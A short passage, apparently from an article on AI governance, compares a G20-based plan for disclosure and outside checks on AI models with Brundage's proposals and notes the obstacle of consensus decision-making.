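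Like Brundage's proposals, the plan includes disclosure and outside checks but does not limit the pace of AI development. Disclosure could still make a later limit easier to negotiate, because governments would learn about dangerous models from one another instead of from spies or the press. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so Burnham would not need to create a new forum. But its members decide by consensus, and the president of one member country has just declared his opposition to global rules on AI.
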